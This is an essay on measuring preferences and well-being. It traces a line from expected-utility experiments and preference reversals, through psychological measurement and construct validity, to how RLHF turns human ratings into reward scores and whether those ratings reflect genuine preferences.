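They set the utility of losing 4¢ at −1 and of winning 6¢ at +1. Once they had found a loss with utility −3, they looked for the win that made a gamble between that loss and the win as good as a gamble between losing 4¢ and winning 6¢. That win had utility +3. In nearly every trial they offered two gambles instead of a gamble and a sure thing, so that any pleasure in gambling would count equally for both options. Because they varied the sums by whole cents, they could only find upper and lower limits for each value. For their first participant, the win with utility +3 was between 11¢ and 12¢.

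Of nineteen male students, fifteen gave usable results. Ten had utility curves that implied they sought risk for wins and avoided it for losses, two had curves that implied the opposite, and three had almost straight lines. The experimenters repeated the procedure with ten of the fifteen between a few days and several weeks later, and nine had curves very similar to their first ones. The experimenters concluded that "for some individuals and under appropriate circumstances" utility can be measured on an interval scale.

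This careful work produced stable readings after several weeks, which is real evidence that the procedure measured something. But Moscati observes that the experimenters considered psychological factors mainly to neutralise them, so that participants would behave as the theory required. The Royal Society's committee had also removed disturbances when it enclosed the thermometer's stem, but people could then use the thermometer in an ordinary room. Several reviewers doubted that the Stanford utilities would apply outside the laboratory or to larger sums. When Davidson and Suppes replaced money with classical music records in 1955, the choices of seven music students were so often circular that it was hard to establish even a ranking.

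### Allais's choices

The French economist Maurice Allais led the opposition to expected utility theory at a conference in Paris in 1952. His best-known argument, published the next year, asks people to make two choices between sums in francs:

| Choice | Option | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 100 million for certain |
| First | 2 | 10% chance of 500 million, 89% chance of 100 million, 1% chance of nothing |
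| Second | 3 | 11% chance of 100 million, otherwise nothing |
| Second | 4 | 10% chance of 500 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people pick options 1 and 4. Let the utility of nothing be 0. Preferring option 1 means that u(100) is greater than 0.10 × u(500) + 0.89 × u(100), and so

0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500).

Preferring option 4 implies the reverse, so no utilities fit both choices, however the person values money. Both options in the first choice include an 89% chance of 100 million, and both options in the second replace it with an 89% chance of nothing. The choices are otherwise the same, and under the independence axiom this difference should not affect whether the person prefers the first or second option in each pair.

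Allais offered this as a thought experiment, and later laboratory tests confirmed that people do choose this way, as Herfeld notes in *What We Learn and Do Not Learn from Ivan Moscati's Historical Account*. Savage himself picked options 1 and 4 when he first saw them, but later decided that he had made a mistake and changed his mind. That is a reasonable way to use the theory as advice, but it does not help an experimenter who wants to infer people's preferences from their actual choices.

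In the 1970s and 1980s experimenters compared different ways of measuring the same person's utility. They could fix a gamble, say a 50% chance of $100, and ask what certain sum would be just as good, or fix the sum and ask what chance of $100 would match it. Someone who says $40 is as good as the 50% gamble should answer 50% when the sum is fixed at $40. John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker found in 1985 that people appeared more averse to risk when asked for a probability. For example, someone who had said $40 might then demand a 60% chance of $100 before giving up $40, which would make the utility of $40 both 0.5 and 0.6.

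Utility measurements depended on how the experimenter asked the question, a failure like the one Regnault found in mercury thermometers, whose readings depended on the type of glass.

### Choosing and pricing

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) found a more basic disagreement. They used pairs of bets worth about the same on average. The "P bet" offered a high probability of a modest win, such as a 99% chance of $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The "$ bet" offered a larger win with a lower probability, such as a 33% chance of $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants first chose between the bets in each pair, and later priced each bet on its own.

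People often chose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet. The opposite inconsistency was much less common:

| Participants | Price requested | Of P bets chosen, share where the $ bet got the higher price | Of $ bets chosen, share where the P bet got the higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets | Lowest selling price | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary bets | Highest buying price | 51% | 27% |
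| 14 students, real bets | Lowest selling price | 56% | 11% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants put a higher price on the $ bet every time they had chosen the P bet.

One of the fourteen students who played for real shows how this could cost a person money. Three times he chose a bet with a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over one with an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600. But Lichtenstein and Slovic record that his final prices were 400 points for the first bet and 550 for the second. A trader could sell him the second bet for 550, swap it for the first, which he preferred, buy that back for 400, and start again with a profit of 150 points.

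This failure of comparability is worse than the one Regnault found. His mercury thermometers gave different readings for the same bath, but any of them would have shown which of two baths was hotter. Choosing and pricing produce different rankings. Using only rankings, as the ordinalists did, therefore does not avoid the problem, because an economist still has to decide which procedure gives the ranking.

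### Why the answers might differ

Careless answers, the simplest explanation, surely contribute to these results but cannot fully explain them. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this explanation by assuming that each person has one true ranking of the two bets and sometimes misreports it, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. If q is the probability that someone truly prefers the P bet, q × (1 − q) cannot exceed 0.25, but fitting the three experiments required values between 0.27 and 0.315.

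Economists suspected that the reversals came from the way preferences were elicited. In the experiment with real bets, Lichtenstein and Slovic had already used a procedure designed to reward honest prices. The participant names the lowest price he would accept for a bet, and a roulette wheel then produces an offer. If the offer is at least as high as his price, he sells at the amount offered, and otherwise he plays the bet. His price determines whether he sells but not the amount he sells for, so he should do best by naming it truthfully. Participants still reversed their preferences, even though they went through every choice and price three times with reminders of their earlier answers. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average. In 1979, the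 economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding with their own controls, but the reversals persisted.

In 1987 Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed that the pricing procedure may not reveal a person's true price if he violates the independence axiom, as Allais's choices suggest many people do. An economist who uses the procedure to test expected utility theory is therefore assuming part of what she wants to test. But this weakness cannot fully explain the reversals, since they were most common in the first experiment, which used only imaginary bets and no roulette wheel.

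Practice may help. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak, who published the procedure in 1964, found that two Yale students came closer to expected utility theory as they got used to the task. The students may have been getting better at expressing their preferences, but they may also have been learning to give the answers the task rewarded. In that case, their agreement with the theory would be no better as evidence than Wedgwood's adjusted clay.

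Other researchers changed the theory. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory (1979) replaces probabilities with weights, so that going from a 99% chance to certainty can count for more than going from 10% to 11%. This explains Allais's choices but brings back Edwards's difficulty, because the experimenter has to estimate the weights and the utilities from the same choices. A fixed set of weights and utilities also can't explain reversals, because it ranks two bets the same way whether a person chooses between them or prices them for sale. To explain reversals, a theory has to let something change with the question or with the options on offer. Regret theory does this by making an option's value depend on what the person gives up for it, but it allows circular preferences, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

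Lichtenstein and Slovic's own explanation was that people price bets and choose between them in different ways. Someone pricing a bet starts from the amount he could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and can compare them feature by feature. Their second experiment supports this. People chose the P bet 73% of the time when the $ bet had the larger possible loss and 34% of the time when the P bet did, but the losses had no such effect on prices. The size of the prize affected prices but not choices. One participant said that his assessment of the $ bet changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

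Lichtenstein and Slovic later reprinted the study in a book called *The Construction of Preference*, whose title has become the name for the idea that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one when they need to answer. This idea fits the evidence on unfamiliar gambles better than the other explanations do. Constructed answers can still be consistent. The student with the 400-point bet priced it at exactly 400 three times, and most of the Stanford participants had similar utility curves weeks apart.

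When a person's choices and prices conflict, it is harder to say which is wrong than when two thermometers disagree. Regnault could assume that a bath has one temperature, but if a person constructs one ranking when choosing and another when pricing, there may be no earlier ranking against which to check either. Some people do treat the conflict as a mistake once they see it. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven participants about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how a trader could exploit them. The other two kept both answers and insisted that both showed how they felt.

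### What economists kept

Suppes had expected industry and government to start measuring the utilities behind important decisions, but in the 1960s economists lost interest and mostly stopped trying to measure individual utilities in the laboratory. They went on using rankings to explain what people buy and expected utility to analyse choices under risk. Moscati thinks they set the psychology aside because it was hard to build into the theory without making it unmanageable, and because the early experiments suggested that the theory predicted choices well enough.

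Many also valued the theory as an account of how a rational person should choose, which Allais's results do not directly refute. A rough utility function that makes most people somewhat averse to risk may be enough to model an insurance market, and the modeller does not need to know any particular person's utility for $600. After the 1970s, behavioural economists studied deviations from the theory in their own right, often with prospect theory, while expected utility remained the usual starting point elsewhere. Researchers now also fit utilities to the choices of language models.

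## Measuring sensation and well-being in psychology

In 1860, the German physicist Gustav Fechner published a method for measuring sensations, eleven years before Jevons wrote about quantities of pleasure. Psychologists have since tried to measure intelligence, personality, attitudes and happiness, using far more elaborate statistics than anyone used on early thermometers.

### Fechner's equal steps

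Fechner's unit was the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can detect. For many stimuli this is roughly a fixed proportion of the starting level. Suppose someone holding a weight notices an increase only when it reaches 10%. Starting from 100 grams, the steps she can notice lead to 110, 121, 133.1 grams and so on. The number of steps from 100 grams to a weight of I grams is

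n = log(I/100) / log(1.1).

A weight of 200 grams is 7.3 steps up, 400 grams is 14.5 and 800 grams is 21.8, so each doubling adds the same number of steps. If every step adds the same amount of sensation, then sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, which is Fechner's law.

An experiment can show that 110 grams feels just heavier than 100, and 440 just heavier than 400, but not that the two steps feel equally large or that such steps add up. Fechner assumed that the steps are equal, much as De Luc had assumed that every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. Chemists argued about De Luc's assumption for decades, but Fechner called his own "self-evident", as Joel Michell explains in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997). Johannes von Kries objected in 1882 that sensations do not add, so it means nothing to call one ten times as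 intense as another.

Michell describes a test that Fechner could have run, based on axioms that the mathematician Otto Hölder published in 1901. A listener hears two sets of three tones, each with a loud, a medium and a quiet tone. Suppose she judges that the gap between loud and medium is the same in both sets, and that the gap between medium and quiet is also the same in both. If gaps in loudness add, she must also judge that the gap between loud and quiet is the same in both. The experiment could prove Fechner wrong, because she might judge that the loud-quiet gaps differ.

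### Campbell against Stevens

Physicists and psychologists argued about such methods on a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which published its final report in 1940. One of their targets was the sone scale of loudness, which Stevens had helped create two years earlier. The members who were not psychologists concluded that nobody had yet measured a sensation.

Norman Campbell recognised two kinds of measurement. Fundamental measurement needs a way to add amounts physically, such as laying rods end to end or putting weights together on one pan of a balance. Derived measurement relies on a law that connects the quantity to others people can already measure, as when a thermometer uses the volume of mercury to measure temperature. Nobody can combine two sensations of loudness to make one twice as loud, and Campbell thought psychologists had found no regularity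 universal enough to count as a law. They had only shown that people can put sensations in a consistent order.

Stevens replied with a broader definition of measurement, the "assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He accepted any rule that was consistent and not random. He agreed that nobody can lay sensations end to end, but thought a scale was justified if it was useful. For example, his scales for a sound's perceived loudness, volume (how large it seems) and density fitted a simple law, loudness = volume × density.

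However, more than one scale can be useful. Under Fechner's law, every rise of 10 decibels, which multiplies a sound's intensity by ten, adds the same amount of loudness. On later versions of the sone scale, the same rise doubles the loudness, so tones of 40, 50, 60 and 70 decibels measure 1, 2, 4 and 8 sones. Both scales follow a consistent rule and put the tones in the same order. But the step from 60 to 70 decibels is the same size as the step from 40 to 50 under Fechner's law and four times as large on the sone scale, and Stevens's definition does not help to decide which is right.

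Psychologists adopted Stevens's definition of measurement anyway. When Michell searched the psychology library of a European university, 39 of the 44 books that defined measurement used a version of it.

### Conjoint measurement

In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that Campbell's requirement for measurement, an operation like laying rods end to end, was stricter than necessary. Their method, conjoint measurement, can test whether attributes are quantities without such an operation. The experimenter varies two factors and only has to rank their joint effects.

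Suppose that people like rewards better the larger they are and the sooner they come. Let u be what the amount contributes to a reward's appeal, and v what the delay in months contributes. If the two contributions add, then:

1. Someone who prefers $20 in two months to $10 in one month has u(20) + v(2) > u(10) + v(1).
2. If she also prefers $30 in one month to $20 today, then u(30) + v(1) > u(20) + v(0).
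3. Adding the two lines and cancelling u(20) and v(1), which appear on both sides, leaves u(30) + v(2) > u(10) + v(0). She should therefore prefer $30 in two months to $10 today.

If she would rather have the $10, no numbers for amounts and delays can fit her choices. Allais's case against expected utility theory works the same way. Step 3 is a real test because the $30 reward is larger but later, so knowing that she likes large and early rewards is not enough to predict her choice.

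If a person passes this test and others like it for a rich enough set of amounts and delays, the experimenter can put both on interval scales. The method also works for factors that multiply, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. A physicist could use it to construct scales of temperature and pressure by ranking the volumes of a gas, without first measuring volume.

Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, defends this kind of mathematics against philosophers who think it has little to do with scientific practice. One of his examples comes from Clark Hull's theory that how well rats solve problems depends on the sum of hunger and the size of the food reward, multiplied by prior learning. Conjoint measurement shows which rankings of performance this formula allows, so experimenters can test it before they have a scale for hunger.

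Psychologists have seldom run such tests. *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement* raises the objection that any behaviour will fail an exact test given enough data, because no behaviour depends on one trait alone. This is true, but Chappuis's precise tests of gas thermometers also found disagreements, and people kept using the thermometers because the disagreements were small. Psychologists could likewise ask how large the violations are.

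### Validity without a standard

Most psychologists took a different approach, which *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out for cases where no accepted standard exists. Psychologists explain test scores by supposing that people have some attribute, such as anxiety, which they call a construct. To find out whether a test measures the construct, they predict how the scores should relate to other things and then check those predictions.

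They usually do this with correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Anxiety becomes the better explanation when further studies find that the scores correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims.

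Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observations. They compared developing this network to the way thermometers replaced touch as the standard of warmth. Intelligence tests had a similar history. Alfred Binet's test was accepted because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements, but by 1955 psychologists would believe a score of 135 even if three teachers called the child stupid.

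Cronbach and Meehl also admitted that psychology's networks were vague. One scale in a widely used personality test came from studies of patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. High scores later turned up among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, school dropouts and professional actors. Clinicians could have guessed each result, but Cronbach and Meehl doubted that anyone could write a short description of behaviour that covered them all. A vague network makes it easy to explain a surprising correlation after the fact. When two tests that should agree do not, the problem may be with either test or with the idea of the construct.

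### Several traits and several methods

A high correlation can also come from the method of measurement. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices had a correlation of 0.63, which he thought unreasonably high. He blamed a "halo effect", in which a rater's general impression of a person affects every rating of that person.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to detect this. (Donald Campbell, a psychologist, is not the physicist on the British committee.) They treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method, and asked researchers to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods. The work on AI preferences mentioned earlier addresses the same problem.

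Here are two invented sets of results for life satisfaction and sociability. In each, people fill in a questionnaire about themselves and a friend rates them.

| Correlation between | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (questionnaire) and satisfaction (friend) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Sociability (questionnaire) and sociability (friend) | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Satisfaction and sociability, both by questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.70 |
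| Satisfaction and sociability, both by friend | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Satisfaction (questionnaire) and sociability (friend) | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Sociability (questionnaire) and satisfaction (friend) | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The first two rows show whether different methods give similar results for the same trait. These correlations should be well above zero and higher than those in the last two rows, where neither the trait nor the method is the same. Preferably, they should also be higher than those in the middle two, where only the method is the same. The good result meets all these conditions. In the bad one, a person's score depends more on who answers the questions than on which trait the questions measure. Campbell and Fiske added that, with three or more traits, the pattern of correlations between traits should be similar whichever methods a researcher uses.

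Most of the real tables they found looked more like the bad result. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another for courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school. The ratings for different traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78 with each other, but the ratings for each trait correlated only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait.

The best results came from a study of 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days. Self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated 0.46 for assertiveness but only 0.14 for "unshakable poise". The ratings did not fully separate even assertiveness from other traits, because self-ratings of assertiveness correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.48, with teammates' ratings of talkativeness.

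Campbell and Fiske defined reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. By these definitions, Regnault's comparison of two air thermometers mainly tested reliability, while Pouillet's comparison of a thermocouple with alcohol thermometers came closer to testing validity.

### Life-satisfaction scales

The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985, has five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life". People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. Diener's team used factor analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying scores that could account for people's answers. A single score accounted for 66% of the variation. This suggests that the five statements largely measure the same thing, although it does not show what that is.

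According to *Construct Validity of the Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2019), the scale correlates between 0.62 and 0.68 with single-question measures of life satisfaction. In the original study, two trained interviewers provided a more independent check by talking to 53 elderly people in Illinois and then rating their well-being. These ratings correlated 0.43 with the scale.

One can turn these figures into something easier to compare with thermometers. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, two methods with a correlation of r put two randomly chosen people in the same order with probability

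1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the angle in radians. A correlation of 0.43 gives 64%, where guessing would give 50%, and correlations of 0.62 to 0.68 give 71% to 74%. Regnault's two air thermometers would have agreed on which of two baths was hotter unless the baths were within a few tenths of a degree of each other.

The agreement between questionnaires may be partly a halo effect, since people who tend to describe everything about themselves favourably will score high on all of them. Diener's team compared their scale with a test of whether people give answers that make them look good, and found a correlation of only 0.02. But *Construct Validity of the Satisfaction with Life Scale* argues that this test really measures agreeableness and conscientiousness, so the result does not rule out a halo effect. The interviews do not rule it out either, because they also relied on what people said about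 themselves.

### Whether validation avoids the question

In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, the philosophers Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) approve of the logic of construct validity, which they see as a form of coherentism, close to Chang's account of thermometers. But they object that in practice psychologists check correlations and mostly avoid asking what well-being is.

Their first complaint is that almost any correlation can look plausible. Well-being questionnaires correlate with things like income, health and friendship, and common sense supports both "money buys happiness" and the opposite. Some researchers prefer asking people how they judge their lives to asking how they feel, because the judgements depend more on circumstances such as income. But a large international survey found that feelings correlated more strongly with being treated with respect, having friends to count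 on and learning new things. If well-being is pleasure, questions about feelings may be the better measure. Researchers cannot settle this from the correlations, because they need a view of well-being to know which correlations a good measure should show.

They also criticise the Positive and Negative Affect Scale, a popular measure of mood. Its designers started with a long list of English words for moods and used factor analysis to shorten it. The final list includes "alert", "attentive" and "strong", but leaves out joy, sadness and peace of mind, which most people would think matter more to happiness.

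Alexandrova and Haybron propose that psychologists should also have to show that a measure captures what makes the construct important. One objection is that psychologists have no training in ethics, and that philosophers, who do, disagree about well-being. Alexandrova and Haybron accept both points but think that even a brief discussion in each validation study would help, and that it should count against a measure if no theory of well-being makes it important. In *Is Well-being a Number?* Alexandrova complains that psychologists mostly test well-being questionnaires against similar ones, but she still thinks a science of well-being can be objective while making value judgements openly.

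This proposal is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on a choice of values. Two research teams with different theories of well-being could follow it carefully and end up with different measures.

### Whether there is a quantity to measure

Michell's criticism applies even to psychologists who agree on what they are trying to measure. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), he argues that they assume attributes like ability are quantities, without testing the assumption or noticing that they have made it. He thinks they were motivated by the fact that measurement made psychology look scientific and helped it win research money.

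Some psychologists thought that newer statistical models escaped the charge. In the best known, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the probability that a person with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty δ is

e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)).

Someone whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds 50% of the time, someone one unit above 73%, and someone two units above 88%. Differences in ability therefore seem to have a definite size.

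Michell points out that these sizes come entirely from people's inconsistency. If an experimenter removed every distraction and lucky guess, anyone with enough ability to solve a problem would always solve it, and everyone else would always fail. The results would then show only the order of people and problems, so a better experiment would yield less information. A defender could reply that some inconsistency belongs to the attribute itself. Someone who chooses tea over coffee nine times in ten may well have a stronger preference for it than someone who chooses it six times in ten. But this assumption also needs testing.

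The psychologists Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied in 2004 that researchers routinely check whether such models fit their data. These checks test the assumption of quantity along with the model's other assumptions, and as Duhem had argued, no experiment tests an assumption alone. Michell responded in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* that what an experiment tests depends on what the experimenter already accepts. He also noted that test designers usually discard questions that fit the model badly. A good fit may then show only that the designers chose their questions well, as with Wedgwood's adjusted clay.

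Michell is right that good fit is only weak evidence that an attribute is a quantity. But he also holds that showing an attribute to be a quantity logically comes before measuring it, and thermometer makers put numbers on their tubes long before Thomson defined absolute temperature. Michell does allow for working in this order, since he would not call psychologists' work pathological if they admitted that they were assuming their attributes were quantities without having tested this, and that someone would have to investigate it.

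### Validity as causation

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that the emphasis on correlations was a mistake. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. A thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because warmth makes the mercury expand. A calendar predicts outdoor temperatures fairly well, but it is not a valid measure of them because warm weather does not change the date.

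This definition explains what is wrong with a questionnaire that correlates with life satisfaction only through a halo effect. It also gives researchers a specific process to look for, the one that leads from the attribute to the answer. But it gives them no way to establish that the attribute exists, which brings back the coordination problem when the attribute is unobservable. The definition is also easy to satisfy, since a questionnaire would count as valid even if satisfaction had a tiny effect on the answers and mood a large one. Cronbach and Meehl had asked for an estimate of how much of the variation in scores comes from the construct, and users of a test need that estimate too.

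Many specialists in testing disagree with Borsboom's group for another reason. They hold that validity belongs to particular interpretations and uses of scores rather than to tests. For example, an arithmetic test might accurately measure what a child has learned this year but poorly predict how she will do as an engineer.

### Why refinement has not brought agreement

Correlation is a much weaker standard than the one thermometer makers used. Across the five readings in Chang's comparison, mercury and water thermometers have a correlation of 0.96, which would be an outstanding result for two psychological tests. Yet the water thermometer reads 5 when the mercury one reads 25. Psychologists cannot easily use a stricter standard, because without a common unit they cannot say how much lower one questionnaire scores than another.

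Most of the work on refining questionnaires has also gone into reliability. Adding questions, discarding those that fit badly and modelling the errors make a questionnaire's results more consistent, but they do not show what it measures. Borsboom (2006) observes that a century of work on better models has barely affected mainstream psychological testing.

When thermometers disagreed, experimenters could often find the cause and correct for it. If a woman rates her own life 6 out of 7 and her sister rates the woman's life 4, a psychologist usually cannot tell whether the woman is exaggerating, her sister is missing something, or the two mean different things by a good life. Better statistics can estimate how often such disagreements occur, but correcting them requires knowing how people arrive at their answers.

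Psychologists have had less reason to solve this problem because their tests are useful without a solution. By 1922, three million children a year were taking some kind of mental test. A school can often use a rough ranking to identify which pupils need extra help, without knowing whether one pupil has twice the ability of another.

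## Human ratings and interviews as measures of what people value

In questionnaires, psychologists mostly ask people about themselves. AI developers more often ask people to judge a model's answers, and infer from those judgements what people want. A smaller group of researchers has interviewed people directly about their values, hoping to train models on the results.

### Turning choices into scores

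In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers connect the reward model's score for each answer, r, to raters' picks between pairs of answers. They use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater picks A. The curve is the same as Rasch's, with a rival answer in place of a problem's difficulty.

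Suppose a rater picks A, but the reward model currently gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2. The formula gives that pick only a 27% chance. Training raises A's score slightly and lowers B's, and makes the same kind of adjustment for thousands of other pairs until the formula gives high probabilities to the picks people made. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has rated, and the developers train the language model to write answers with high scores.

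The formula makes predictions that a developer can check. If 75 of 100 raters pick A over B, their scores should differ by log 3, or about 1.10. If 75 of 100 also pick B over C, the scores of A and C should differ by about 2.20, and about 90 of 100 raters should pick A over C. If only 75 do, and the gap isn't due to chance, no set of scores fits all three results.

Adding 5 to every score changes none of these predictions, so the zero is arbitrary. Since raters only compare answers to the same prompt, a developer could also add 5 to the scores for one prompt and 50 to the scores for another without changing the predictions. If a recipe and a piece of medical advice both score 3, that therefore doesn't show that people like them equally.

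If the formula is right, differences between scores for the same prompt have definite sizes, as on an interval scale. But the unit depends on how inconsistent the raters are, which was Michell's complaint about Rasch's model. If the same 100 raters got tired and picked at random half the time, A would beat B about 62 or 63 times, and the gap would shrink from 1.10 to 0.51 even though nobody's preferences had changed. The gap would be 1.10 both if three quarters of the raters strongly preferred A and the rest strongly preferred B, and if every rater slightly preferred A and picked it three times in four.

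The usual models also assume that the odds of picking A over B don't depend on which other options are available. Suppose raters divide evenly between a short answer and a long one, and a developer adds a near-copy of the long answer. All three answers have the same score, so a three-way version of the formula gives each a third of the picks. But the people who like short answers would still pick the short one, so it would keep half. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that this assumption can lead training to reward answers that conflict with people's preferences, and that it hinders new ways of putting questions to raters.

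### Whether there is a preference to report

A better formula would not help if the rater had no preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several political issues, people's earlier answers had little connection with their later answers to the same questions. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such responses non-attitudes.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* applies this idea to AI training. It places responses on a range from non-attitudes, which contain no information about what someone values, to genuine preferences, and recommends a different treatment for each kind:

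| Kind of response | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Wildly different ratings of the same trivial item | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rating changes with the wording, or with which consideration comes to mind | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The rating makes no sense, such as a high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen the raters |
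| Genuine preference | The rating is stable, survives rewording and predicts behaviour | Use it for training |

To tell them apart, the paper proposes four checks. Researchers can show a rater the same item again later, reword it, reverse the order of the two answers, or ask about several items that involve the same value. Regnault's test of comparability also varied details that should not have mattered. The paper estimates that the simplest check, repeating 5% of the items, would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 rating project.

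None of the four checks can show whether raters understand the question in the same way. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both can rate consistently while measuring different things. This may be common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted the sources of disagreement between raters into ten categories and found that most disagreements came from factors like vague tasks and the style of the answers, rather than simple noise.

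### The same item, rated twice

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* tries its checks on two existing datasets. Both contain scores out of 100 rather than choices between two answers, so the results apply only indirectly to the Bradley–Terry formula.

In the first dataset, PRISM, people scored models' answers in conversation. The researchers found 136 pairs of near-duplicate answers that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. In about half of these pairs, the two answers were not quite identical, so the rater may have noticed a real difference. The researchers therefore concentrated on 44 pairs in which the prompt, answer and model were the same. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

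The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In a typical constructed preference, a rater gave a score of 87 and later 54 to a model's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem either balanced or evasive. But the researchers did not know what the raters were thinking, and sorted the cases largely by content. They could think of no reason to prefer one score for a greeting over another, so they counted all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes. They also looked only at pairs with large differences, so the 44 cases don't show how often raters contradict themselves.

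For the second dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI were. The researchers fixed two points on the scale, with a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and a request for help with trafficking children at 100. Raters used their own judgement for everything in between. They disagreed most about requests of medium to high harmfulness, much as mercury and alcohol thermometers agreed at 0°C and 100°C but differed between those points.

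*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* picks out three pairs of requests from this dataset that ask for much the same thing in different words:

| Subject of the two requests | Average rating of each | Raters who put them more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

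For the app, many raters changed their ratings a lot, but the changes nearly cancelled out. Someone who only needed the average could have used either wording. For the reactor, the average moved by 15 points, so adding more raters would not have removed the effect. One rater gave the two reactor requests 100 and 0. But a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some raters may have thought that one of the reactor requests was more dangerous.

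In another experiment, described in *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had people compare unfamiliar texts and then secretly swapped some of their choices. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, which suggests that people often don't keep track of what they chose. Missing a swap is weaker evidence against stable preferences than changing a rating would be, because someone who has forgotten which text she chose might still choose the same one again.

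### Removing inconsistent raters

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* claims that removing inconsistent raters from the *PluriHarms* data reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points.

The researchers divided the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. For each of the 150 requests, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote, counting a rating above 50 as "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 requests (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine the two comparisons. The 13 points is the gap between the average ratings of the two halves. Since the halves are about equal in size, removing one would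 move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

Verdicts also flip more easily in this dataset than they would in most, because Li and colleagues chose borderline cases and designed 64% of the requests to fall near the middle of the range of harm.

A more serious problem is how the researchers defined "inconsistent" in this part of the paper. They grouped the requests by theme, such as child safety or privacy, and compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of requests. If the two were about equal, they treated the person's preferences on that theme as weak or absent. But a theme might contain five requests that run from harmless to appalling. A rater who gives all five a 90 looks perfectly consistent, while one who gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 looks inconsistent, even if she judged each one carefully and would give the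 same ratings next month.

This may partly explain why the raters who counted as more consistent also judged requests to be more harmful (the correlation between inconsistency and average rating was −0.65). The paper interprets this as a sign that unstable judgements tend to be permissive. It could also mean that some people rate every request on an alarming subject as very harmful. In that case, a developer who removed the "inconsistent" half of the raters would make the model stricter while believing she was only cleaning the data.

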